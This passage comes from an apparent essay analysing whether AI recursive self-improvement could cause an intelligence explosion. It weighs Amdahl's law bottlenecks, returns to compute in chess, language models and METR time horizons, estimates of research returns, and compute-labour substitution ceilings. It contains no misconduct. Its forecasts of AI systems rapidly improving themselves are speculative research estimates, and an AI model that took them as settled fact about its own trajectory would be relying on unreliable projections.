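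Thorstad credits the argument to the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, but their *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019) discusses the tasks and inputs an economy needs to produce goods or ideas, not algorithms. The paper starts from an observation by the economist William Baumol. When productivity rises quickly in one sector, such as farming, that sector tends to shrink as a share of the economy, while the share of slower sectors grows. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". The same effect appears in Amdahl's law, where the steps that aren't sped up take a growing share of the remaining time.

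A superintelligence might raise productivity without limit in some tasks but not in others. Output would then depend on the others, and growth may be slow if natural laws restrict them. Computers have become about 10^11 times as fast since the Second World War, but power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics leaves little room for improvement. Economic growth has not accelerated in that time.

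Two other results in the chapter are less helpful to Thorstad. One comes from a simple model that separates cognitive from physical tasks. Essential physical tasks hold back the production of goods in this model, but an AI working on its own intelligence can still improve explosively if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. So a bottleneck in the economy doesn't necessarily slow the self-improvement loop.

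In the other result, on gradual automation of research, Aghion and colleagues suppose that every year machines take over a constant fraction of the research tasks that people still do. A fixed number of researchers then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so the number of people per task grows exponentially. The tasks left to people remain a bottleneck, yet research effort keeps growing. In Amdahl's terms, each time the resistant share halves, the limit on the speedup doubles. Thorstad is right that a single bottleneck can slow growth, but it will hold growth at a fixed level only if nobody makes progress on the bottleneck.

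### Weak links

Charles Jones, who co-wrote the chapter, has since developed the argument under the name "weak links". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) points out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

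Jones quantified this in a May 2026 talk, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so an infinite supply of it would make the country only 2% richer. Amdahl's formula gives the same answer if shares of spending replace shares of time. Removing 2% of the total gives a speed-up of 1/0.98, or about 1.02. The estimate assumes that the other 98% stays the same. Software that discovers drugs or designs better chips would change that 98% too, so the estimate is a poor guide to the effects of AI that does research.

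The talk also compares the economy to a chain with 20 links, in which making 17 of them infinitely strong may help very little. A literal chain would be no stronger if its weakest link was among the other three. But if a process consists of 20 consecutive steps that take equally long, making 17 of them instant makes the whole process 6.7 times as fast. Whether AI research resembles the chain or the sequence of steps depends on how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

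Jones sums up the talk by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly". As machines take over the weak links one by one, more output pays for more ideas, and those ideas automate more tasks. The gains come late because most of the links have to be automated first. Jones's example of the delay is self-driving cars, whose development has taken more than 20 years since a famous 2005 desert race. Another example is radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

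In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey objects to the model. It comes from a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which they forecast that AI will raise output by 4% by 2040 and that an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the model, new ideas improve productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but Coey expects companies to aim their research at the tasks that hold them back, because that is more profitable. The model also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it can't represent an AI that improves itself. And it has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce that slows growth in the model.

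Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them, and doesn't offer a rival forecast. But the objections are still good ones when applied to self-improvement. The 100-million-fold increase in transistors made so little difference because people still had to choose what to compute, and an AI doing research would take over that choice. If it also takes over most of the other tasks in AI research, the weak links in the rest of the economy could persist for decades without slowing self-improvement much, as long as the process can run on existing chips.

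### The dispute over *AI 2027*

Amdahl's law came up in a debate about *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The forecasters estimated how long researchers without AI help would need to reach each of several milestones. By their estimates, going from an AI that codes better than the best engineers to one that surpasses humans at everything would take more than a century. They then assumed that AI would speed up the research enough for the whole sequence to take a few years. The last column of the table follows from Amdahl's law.

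| Milestone | Assumed speed-up of AI research | Most of the work that can stay at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 0.4% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | 0.05% |

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a 2025 LessWrong post, Steve Newman argued that such speed-ups are possible only if AI accelerates almost every detail of the work. Besides running experiments, people building a better model collect and clean data, design tests, manage training runs and check for safety problems. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. In the comments, Newman imagined 200 activities that each take at least 0.1% of the effort. If AI helps little with ten of them, those ten make up at least 1% of the work, and research can go at most 100 times as fast.

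The forecasters had already answered a simpler version of this objection. Suppose that implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up at all. Amdahl's law then limits the speedup to a doubling if researchers still need the same number of experiments. But if AI is much better at choosing experiments, they need fewer. If one experiment in two succeeds instead of one in ten, each success takes a fifth as many experiments, and progress is at least five times as fast. Newman replied that this works when progress is the product of two factors, but that real AI research has too many different activities for better choices to compensate for all of them.

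Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the milestone definitions already deal with the problem. A superhuman AI researcher has to do the whole job of the best human researcher, including whatever task would otherwise be the bottleneck, so one can read each milestone as a statement about the AI's weakest relevant skill. Newman agreed, and told one of the forecasters that the post's statements about Amdahl's law rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. But Newman thought such a broad definition made the forecast's 1.5 to 10 years of human work between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher unreasonably short.

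That seems the right place for the disagreement. Defining the milestone to rule out weak skills doesn't help an AI reach it any sooner. Until then, Newman's ten stubborn activities would still limit the speed-up, and the AI might take a long time to acquire the last few skills.

Greenblatt also pointed out that an AI doesn't have to be better than people at the activities that are hardest to automate in order to speed them up. If it is merely as good but works 30 times as fast, the last 1% of the work takes a thirtieth of the time, and the limit on the overall speedup rises from 100-fold to 3,000-fold. Newman answered that speed doesn't help where the AI isn't competent at all, and that a large number of fast AIs that choose experiments poorly might be worth little. Both can be right, because they describe different stages of development.

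Greenblatt's other test case was pure mathematics, on the assumption that it needs no experiments or extra computing. If the thousand best mathematicians were each copied a billion times, and every copy ran at a thousand times human speed, mathematics would surely advance more than a thousand times as fast, even though it too involves many different activities. Listing a field's activities therefore isn't enough to show that its progress is limited. The limit has to come from something outside the researchers that they can't speed up, and Greenblatt thought that for AI research this would have to be compute.

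Another commenter questioned whether the list of steps is fixed. Evolution could not produce something 50,000 times as heavy as the largest bird within a thousand years, because some parts of its process take millions of years. Humans built aeroplanes that heavy without speeding up those parts, using only methods that work within a human lifetime. A capable AI might likewise avoid any research method that needs months of experiments. It could train many very small models quickly and save large training runs for the ideas that work.

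Newman replied that AIs in 2025 were nowhere near good enough at planning to work around their own weaknesses. Newman added that discoveries from small models might improve only some aspects of large ones, and that better algorithms alone would not speed up everything else. The commenter conceded that progress might well be slow. The analogy shows that a slow step that is necessary now may not always be necessary, but it gives no reason to expect a replacement for any particular step.

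One commenter asked whether the law could favour AI instead, since human researchers must also have a weakest skill and an AI might be a hundred times better at it. Newman answered that human AI research doesn't depend on a single long step of that kind. That is probably true, but the shares in Newman's example are shares of human effort. An AI would spend its time differently, so an activity that takes people 1% of their time could take up a much larger or smaller share of an AI's.

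The participants named some steps that would be hard to avoid. One listed physical tasks such as replacing failed chips, laying network cables and waiting for a new power supply, which often need technicians on site. Even after an AI has designed a better data centre, it has to wait for someone to build it. A superlinear algorithm is easier to work around than these physical steps, because an approximate answer is often good enough.

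## Whether doubling compute doubles intelligence

Doubling compute lets a cubic algorithm handle a problem only 26% larger. Premise 4, that intelligence is proportional to the size of problem a system can handle, turns this into a gain of only 26% in intelligence. Researchers have measured how chess programs, weather forecasts and language models improve with compute, and nearly all of them find diminishing returns of some kind. How sharply the returns appear to diminish depends a great deal on the scale used to measure performance.

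### Chess, weather and oil

Felten's main evidence in the 2018 post for Princeton CITP is a chart of chess programs' Elo ratings, which are based on players' results against one another. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64% of the points in their games, where a draw counts as half a win. The best programs' ratings rose in an almost straight line for more than 30 years, while hardware speed and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially.

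Felten then supposes that designing machines is like playing chess. If a machine's rate of progress in design is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, intelligence at time T grows roughly as T log T. This is barely faster than linear growth, since intelligence rises 2.3-fold between T = 100 and T = 200 instead of doubling, and it is close to the earlier growth model with p = 2. Felten finds this plausible enough to cast doubt on Good's word "unquestionably", but doesn't claim to know that machine design works this way.

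In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) looked for the same pattern in five fields. They collected data on performance and the computing power used to achieve it, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The table adds the change in performance that their slopes imply for a doubling of computing power.

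| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the compute | Gain from doubling it | Variation that compute explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 73 points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 74 points | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | Error 0.33 °F smaller | 0.10 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 2 points | 87% |
| Offshore oil drilling (BP) | 33 | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 13 points | 85% |

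The evidence in the last two rows is weak. About 200 papers on protein folding yielded only five usable figures for computing power. The oil result covers one company, because two others had too little data and a third had implausible data. It also leaves out the trend of drilling getting harder as the easy sites run out. A gain of 43 percentage points per tenfold increase can't continue for long, since a success rate can't exceed 100%.

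A more general problem is that algorithms improved over the same years as hardware, so the slopes probably overstate the effect of compute. For chess this bias seems modest. Thompson and colleagues quote an estimate by the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, that a machine ten times faster would gain about 200 points.

Superlinear algorithms account for part of the pattern. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, a chess program must examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation, which is cubic growth, as in the argument's original example. By this rule, the European forecasting centre's move from 210-kilometre blocks in 1979 to 9-kilometre blocks in 2016 multiplied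 the computation by about 13,000.

Thorstad uses these results to argue that exponential growth in computing brings at best linear growth in performance. Thorstad adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which many readers will find hard to believe. Thorstad challenges anyone who believes it to define "intelligence" in that claim and to produce performance measures that consistently grow exponentially.

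### The choice of scale

The chess evidence is hard to interpret because Elo ratings measure strength on a logarithmic scale. In the Elo model, the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths, and a gap of 400 points corresponds to a ratio of ten. Chess programs gain 242 points from ten times the compute, which makes them about four times as strong. Doubling the compute makes them 52% stronger. A program that gains 50 points a year doubles its strength every 2.4 years. As Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, one could describe the same chess record as linear or exponential progress.

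Readers raised this objection in 2018, and Felten answered it that year in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*. Felten uses "ExpElo" for a rating that grows exponentially when Elo grows linearly, and agrees that the two make identical predictions. Felten prefers Elo as more natural because chess officials adopted it long before the debate about AI and the US Chess Federation's skill classes are each 200 Elo points wide.

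That seems a weak reason in this context. Evenly spaced classes are convenient for grouping human players, but a self-improvement loop depends on how much research a system gets done, which chess officials had no reason to consider. One commenter, Sami Liedes, went further and argued that players can only be ordered from worse to better, so any numbers attached to that ordering are arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess, but that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition, which Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* discusses. But error rates are similarly ambiguous. Reducing errors from 2% to 1% halves the number of mistakes but raises accuracy only from 98% to 99%.

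The growth rate in Felten's forecast depends heavily on the scale used to measure intelligence. If intelligence grows as T log T on one scale, then on the exponential version of that scale the same machines' intelligence grows as T^T, which eventually outpaces any ordinary exponential. So we can learn little from the phrase "barely faster than linear" until someone explains what an extra unit of intelligence enables a machine to do.

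Ord argues that many claims about acceleration have this weakness, but that the condition for a vertical asymptote mostly avoids it. If a quantity passes every finite level before some date, its logarithm does too. Felten's curve has no vertical asymptote on either scale. Any two measures give the same result as long as neither can grow without limit while the other stays bounded.

Some pairs of measures fail that test. For example, an engineer might track the average time a machine runs between failures, or the percentage of jobs it gets right. If the machine becomes perfect on a certain date, the first measure goes to infinity while the second reaches 100%. The infinite value doesn't mean that anything impossible has happened, and the machine may still be unable to do any other kind of job.

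Chess has a ceiling on both of Felten's scales, because no program can do better than perfect play. Suppose a program errs on 1% of its moves and games last 50 moves. In Felten's simplified calculation, it plays about half its games perfectly and earns half the points in those, so it scores at least 25% against a perfect opponent. That puts it within 200 Elo points of the maximum. Felten cites research by Ken Regan suggesting a maximum of around 3600. He put Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, the best program at the time, at perhaps 3500. The ceiling comes from the rules of chess, so it isn't evidence of how close AI research is to a ceiling of its own.

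### Prediction error

For language models, the oldest evidence comes from scaling laws for prediction error. Text is partly unpredictable, so some of the error is unavoidable, and the rest is called reducible. Suppose the reducible error is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. Doubling the compute then multiplies that error by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, a cut of about 3%. Halving the reducible error would take 2^20, or roughly a million, times as much compute.

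OpenAI researchers fitted an exponent of about this size in 2020. Two years later, the DeepMind team behind Chinchilla estimated the unavoidable part of the error separately, and their fit implies an exponent of about 0.15 for the rest, the reducible error. On that estimate, doubling the compute cuts the reducible error by about 10%, and halving it takes about a hundred times the compute.

Either figure sounds like a poor return partly because this measure is also a logarithm. For each token, the error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If extra compute lowers the average error by 0.01, the model typically gives the right token 1% more probability. Over 1,000 tokens those gains multiply, so the probability of the whole passage rises by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Much of the gain will concern the passage's wording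 and not whether it is correct, so neither 1% nor 22,000 is a sensible estimate of how much more intelligent the model is.

### Time horizons

The evaluation organisation METR uses a more practical measure, the time horizon. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and estimates the length of task that an AI completes half the time. An AI with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take an expert two hours. From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, which means it grew about 3.3-fold a year. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new estimates mostly fell within the uncertainty ranges of the old ones.

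This is the kind of exponentially growing measure that Thorstad asked for. But training compute and algorithmic efficiency also grew exponentially, so the trend alone doesn't show what doubling compute achieves.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, isolated the effect of compute by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because each family's developer used nearly the same algorithms for every size. They inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They found that the horizon grows as compute to the power 0.454, so doubling the compute makes the horizon 37% longer, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute.

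This evidence is limited because it covers only two model families. The gains also levelled off among the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the biggest model had the least text relative to its size. Whitfill and colleagues got a better fit after correcting for this, but a slight flattening remained. If the flattening is real, the next doubling will lengthen the horizon by less than 37%.

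A second estimate comes from a scale that combines many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to give each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number. The numbers are chosen so that the gap between the two predicts the model's score along an S-shaped curve, with a predicted score of 50% when they are equal. As with Elo, each additional unit of capability multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units.

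Ho and colleagues expected capability to rise linearly with the logarithm of compute within three families of Llama models, and their average slope gives a gain of about 0.12 units per doubling of compute. GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5, so closing that gap with compute alone would take nearly five doublings. They also found that capability predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well, so linear gains in capability correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon. Together, the two fits imply that the time horizon grows as compute to the power 0.62, or 54% per doubling.

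The gap between 37% and 54% comes mostly from the choice of models. With the slope for Llama 3.1 alone, Ho and colleagues' method gives an exponent of about 0.44, almost the same as Whitfill and colleagues found using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. This agreement is reassuring about the method, but it is hardly independent confirmation.

### Separating compute from better algorithms

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. With an exponent of 0.454, effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year for the time horizon to grow 3.3-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms contributed a factor of about 3.5, which leaves a factor of about 4 for training compute. If we ignored algorithms and compared growth in the time horizon with growth in training compute alone, we would conclude that doubling compute makes the time horizon 84% longer,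 more than twice the 37% that the comparison within families suggests.

Ho and colleagues give algorithms an even larger share. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls sixfold a year. At constant compute, better algorithms would add 0.3 units of capability a year, out of the 0.55 units the best models gained. The estimate is very uncertain, since their three Llama families give yearly factors from 1 to 50.

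The division between compute and algorithms may also be partly artificial. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some innovations save much more compute in large models than in small ones. Two of these could account for most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023: the switch from an older network design to the transformer, and Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and text. A developer who had discovered both but never bought more chips would have gained much less from them, and one who bought the chips but kept the old design would have seen worse returns to compute.

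Published rates of algorithmic progress can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this is true of three estimates that are all roughly three- to fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a far higher figure by measuring the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability. Matching an existing level may well be easier than reaching a new one, so we shouldn't assume that a self-improving AI at the frontier would progress by a factor of 60 a year.

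### Reasoning models

Most of these fits concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, developers have also put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and into letting the model reason at length before it answers. OpenAI's launch charts for o1, its first such reasoning model, showed accuracy on a mathematics exam rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute spent on reinforcement learning and on reasoning. Returns therefore diminished here too, although exam accuracy is one of the measures with a ceiling.

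AI progress has sped up since the first reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. When Epoch AI splits the record by date instead, the rate is similar, at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, 40 more than the original GPT-4.

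The gain from compute depends on how it is used. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on further training of a smaller model. GPT-5 still scores 150.0 on the index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Among the Llama 3.1 models, a similar gain, from 115.4 for the model with 8 billion parameters to 129.0 for the one with 405 billion, took about 50 times the compute. Any estimate of what a doubling achieves therefore applies to one way of using compute, and the returns can improve abruptly when someone finds a better way.

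Extra compute at run time can give nearly proportional returns when a computer can check the answers. Suppose an AI proves a difficult theorem in one attempt out of 20, and a proof checker rejects the failures. Two independent attempts succeed 9.75% of the time, almost twice as often as one, and 14 attempts succeed slightly more than half the time. After that the gains shrink, because the AI usually has a proof already. Extra attempts don't help at all with a theorem the AI cannot prove.

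### What the time horizon leaves out

Ord warns against treating time horizons as a measure of general intelligence, because a time horizon resembles the average time between failures. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks METR uses, however long they were. It could still be bad at learning from few examples, learning on the job or having original ideas. Another system might also solve much harder computer tasks with much less compute.

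A time horizon is a duration, not a speed, so a longer one doesn't necessarily mean the AI will build its successor sooner. An AI that can work for a month without help could still take the whole month.

METR also began to run out of long tasks in 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an uncertainty range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. Such a measurement can't show whether the returns to compute are still 37% per doubling.

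### When small advantages are enough

Gwern accepts that returns to computing may diminish but argues that the consequences need not be small. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 113 times as many as a cat's. Gwern doubts that the difference in behaviour is proportional to the difference in neurons, but humans have changed the planet far more than cats have.

Competition is one reason a small improvement can have a large effect. An athlete can win a race by a fraction of a second and take the whole prize. Profits in shipping are only a few per cent of revenue, so a company that removes the last one or two per cent of waste from its routes may gain a large advantage over its rivals. In Gwern's chess example, the 2016 program Komodo has an expected score of 94% in a game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If its chance of winning each game is also 94%, Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game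 matches.

Doubling a chess program's compute gives it a modest advantage in a single game but a large one over a long match. The program gains 73 Elo points, which give it an expected score of 60% against the version with half the compute. Ignoring draws, it would win a 25-game match about 85% of the time and a 101-game match about 98% of the time.

Small advantages can also compound in research, even though a rival's weakness doesn't make a difficult experiment easier. Gwern suggests that scientific output may be the product of several qualities, such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. If there are five such qualities and each improves by 10%, output rises by 61%. Similarly, an AI that gets each of a project's 100 steps right 99% of the time completes the project 37% of the time, and halving its per-step error rate raises its completion rate to 61%.

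This compounding helps explain why time horizons can grow quickly while accuracy on each step improves slowly. The gain of 37% per doubling already includes whatever effect more reliable steps have on long tasks, so adding the compounding to it would count that effect twice.

### What "twice as intelligent" could mean

"Twice as intelligent" has no fixed meaning on several of these scales. Adding 1,000 points to every player's Elo rating would leave the system's predictions unchanged, so a rating of 3000 isn't twice as good as 1500 in any useful sense. In a second set of fits, Thompson and colleagues take the logarithm of Elo ratings and find that doubling compute raises a rating by about 3.5%, but that percentage depends on where Elo's arbitrary zero is set.

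Other measures can be compared with premise 4. The last column below gives the running-time exponent at which doubling compute would increase the size of the largest solvable problem by the same factor.

| Measure | Effect of doubling compute | Equivalent running-time exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of separate tasks, using twice as many copies of an AI | 2 times | 1 |
| Time horizon, from Ho and colleagues' fits | 1.54 times | 1.6 |
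| Strength at chess, from Thompson and colleagues' fit | 1.52 times | 1.7 |
| Time horizon, from Whitfill and colleagues' fit | 1.37 times | 2.2 |
| Elo rating at chess | 73 points more | No equivalent |
| Reducible prediction error, with an exponent of 0.05 | 3% less | No equivalent |

The premise's main idea still holds if ability is measured by task length or odds of winning, because doubling compute less than doubles either one. But the measured gains are all larger than the 26% that a cubic algorithm would give. They also follow power laws, so on these measures exponential growth in compute produces exponential growth in ability, not the linear growth that Thorstad describes. The exponents summarise how whole systems have performed and were not derived from an algorithm's running time. A better training method could change them without making any routine faster.

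If intelligence is measured by the number of tasks done, doubling compute doubles it. A developer with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of the same AI, which will do twice as many separate tasks even though no copy is more intelligent.

A self-improvement loop depends on research output, which probably falls between these cases. The developer can use extra compute to train a better model or to run more copies of the current one, whichever produces more research. If duplication follows the earlier example with λ = 0.7, twice as many copies produce 62% more research, provided they also have twice the compute for their experiments. The gain would then be at least 62% even if returns to intelligence were very poor.

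But λ might not stay constant as the number of copies grows. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers may be limited by how well they can divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results. A thousand copies could usefully test a thousand separate ideas, but they might be little better than one at working out how the results fit together.

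## Whether research compute is the bottleneck

Premise 5 is that compute does not grow fast enough to make up for a slow algorithm. The strongest version today doesn't depend on a slow algorithm. If AI can do everything an AI researcher does, a developer can run an enormous research staff, but testing their ideas still takes compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. The leading companies employ thousands. Research compute can't grow as suddenly, because adding more requires new chips and data centres.

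Most writers simplify the question by assuming that hardware stays fixed. They ask whether AI could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone keeps accelerating progress. Fixed hardware makes this harder than it would be in practice, since training compute has recently grown about fourfold a year.

### Estimates of the returns to research

In the simplest models, a software explosion happens if the returns to research, r, are above 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) explains how to estimate r before AI takes over the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast cumulative human research effort has grown. If efficiency doubles every nine months while cumulative effort doubles every twelve, r is 12/9, or about 1.3.

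Epoch AI made all but the last of these estimates, and Eth and Davidson made the last one.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition, training efficiency | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure compares a 28% yearly improvement in the median family of algorithms with 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computing degrees, and Eth and Davidson advise readers to treat it very cautiously. Even for image recognition, which has the best data, the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both a fizzle and an explosion. The estimate also measures effort by the number of researchers, which is wrong if their average quality changed.

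In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from the figure of 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it five times.

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Research compute stops growing | 3 |
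| Researchers no longer get larger hardware, with new easy ideas to find | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting point only because the adjustments nearly cancel. Each is a judgement, and some could decide the outcome alone. For example, Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter because research compute stops growing. If they had halved it instead, the same later steps would have left r near 0.8, and progress would slow down. They treat values of r from 0.4 to 3.6 as equally likely on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of the probability above 1.

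Their simulation begins when AI can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. They assume that this immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. After that, r determines whether progress accelerates. The value of r falls to zero as software approaches a limit, which they put at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the starting efficiency.

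With these ranges, Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that AI makes more than three years of progress in one year, and a 20% chance that it makes more than ten. A year of progress means the combined progress that hardware and software have recently made in a year. They credit software with half of that, so software alone has to make six years' worth of its usual progress to count as three years. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

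More recent estimates lead to the same conclusion. Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation.

According to a 2026 newsletter post from Epoch AI, several estimates of r assume that software efficiency triples each year, but a tenfold gain is now a better guess. That correction alone would roughly double r, because a tenfold gain is 2.1 times as many doublings as a threefold one. But the post gives a plausible range of 2 to 50 for the yearly factor, and argues that these calculations attribute to researchers some progress that came from growing compute.

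### A ceiling on the speed of research

Davidson and Houlden assume that the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research compute is exactly 1. Economists represent other possibilities with a constant-elasticity production function:

research speed = [α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C is research compute and L is research labour, both relative to their present amounts. The weight α (alpha) sets how much compute counts, and ρ (rho) determines how well one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ).

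With ρ = −1, equal weights and compute fixed at its present level, the formula becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/L). This is Amdahl's law for a process in which half of the work gets faster, so research can never go more than twice as fast. Whenever ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and research speed approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). The table uses equal weights and fixed compute.

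| ρ | Elasticity | Speed with 100 times the labour | With a million times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | 250,000 | No ceiling |

Researchers at Epoch AI argued that a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold if the elasticity were 0.7, a figure they took from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study of American factories. That elasticity corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that estimates of ρ from the wider economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, these give ceilings from about 2 to 100.

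A ceiling also changes what a given r implies. Once research reaches its maximum speed, cumulative effort grows only in proportion to time, so software efficiency grows as time to the power r. With r = 1.2, each doubling then takes about 1.8 times as long as the one before, whereas without the ceiling the doublings would speed up.

Davidson treats the weight α as less important and sets it at one half, but the ceiling is very sensitive to it. In interviews for *AI 2027*, AI researchers guessed that their progress would be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute. With ρ = −0.4, equal weights imply a 75% slowdown. A weight of 0.15 for compute matches the researchers' guess and raises the ceiling from about 6 to about 115. These are only guesses about a cut in compute, but they show that an elasticity estimated from factories isn't enough to settle the question, even if it applies to AI research.

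Unlimited labour is a simplification, because AI researchers run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between compute for experiments, for running the AI researchers and for training the next model, and any of the three could run short. With fixed hardware, a developer can get more AI labour by taking chips from experiments or by making the AIs more efficient.

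More copies also don't help with work that AI cannot do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both increasing the research that each unit of compute supplies and shrinking the share of tasks that only humans can do. If only efficiency improved, AIs could do more of the tasks they had already mastered, but the tasks left to humans would limit total research output.

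None of these limits contains a running-time exponent. A negative ρ would impose the same ceiling even if every experiment used only linear-time algorithms. A superlinear algorithm can increase the compute that experiments need, but it doesn't determine how well good ideas can replace experiments.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Economists can estimate the elasticity from how companies divide their research budgets between staff and compute. Suppose compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If compute is a poor substitute for staff, companies will spend a growing share of their budgets on staff, so that staff don't become the bottleneck. If compute can easily do the work of staff, companies will shift their spending towards compute.

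In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) applied this method to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, taking headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and compute prices from chip rental rates. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

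The basic calculation gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58, which means that when wages rise 10% relative to the price of compute, companies use about 28% more compute per employee. At that elasticity, a fixed supply of compute would not cap research progress, because companies could substitute labor for compute easily enough.

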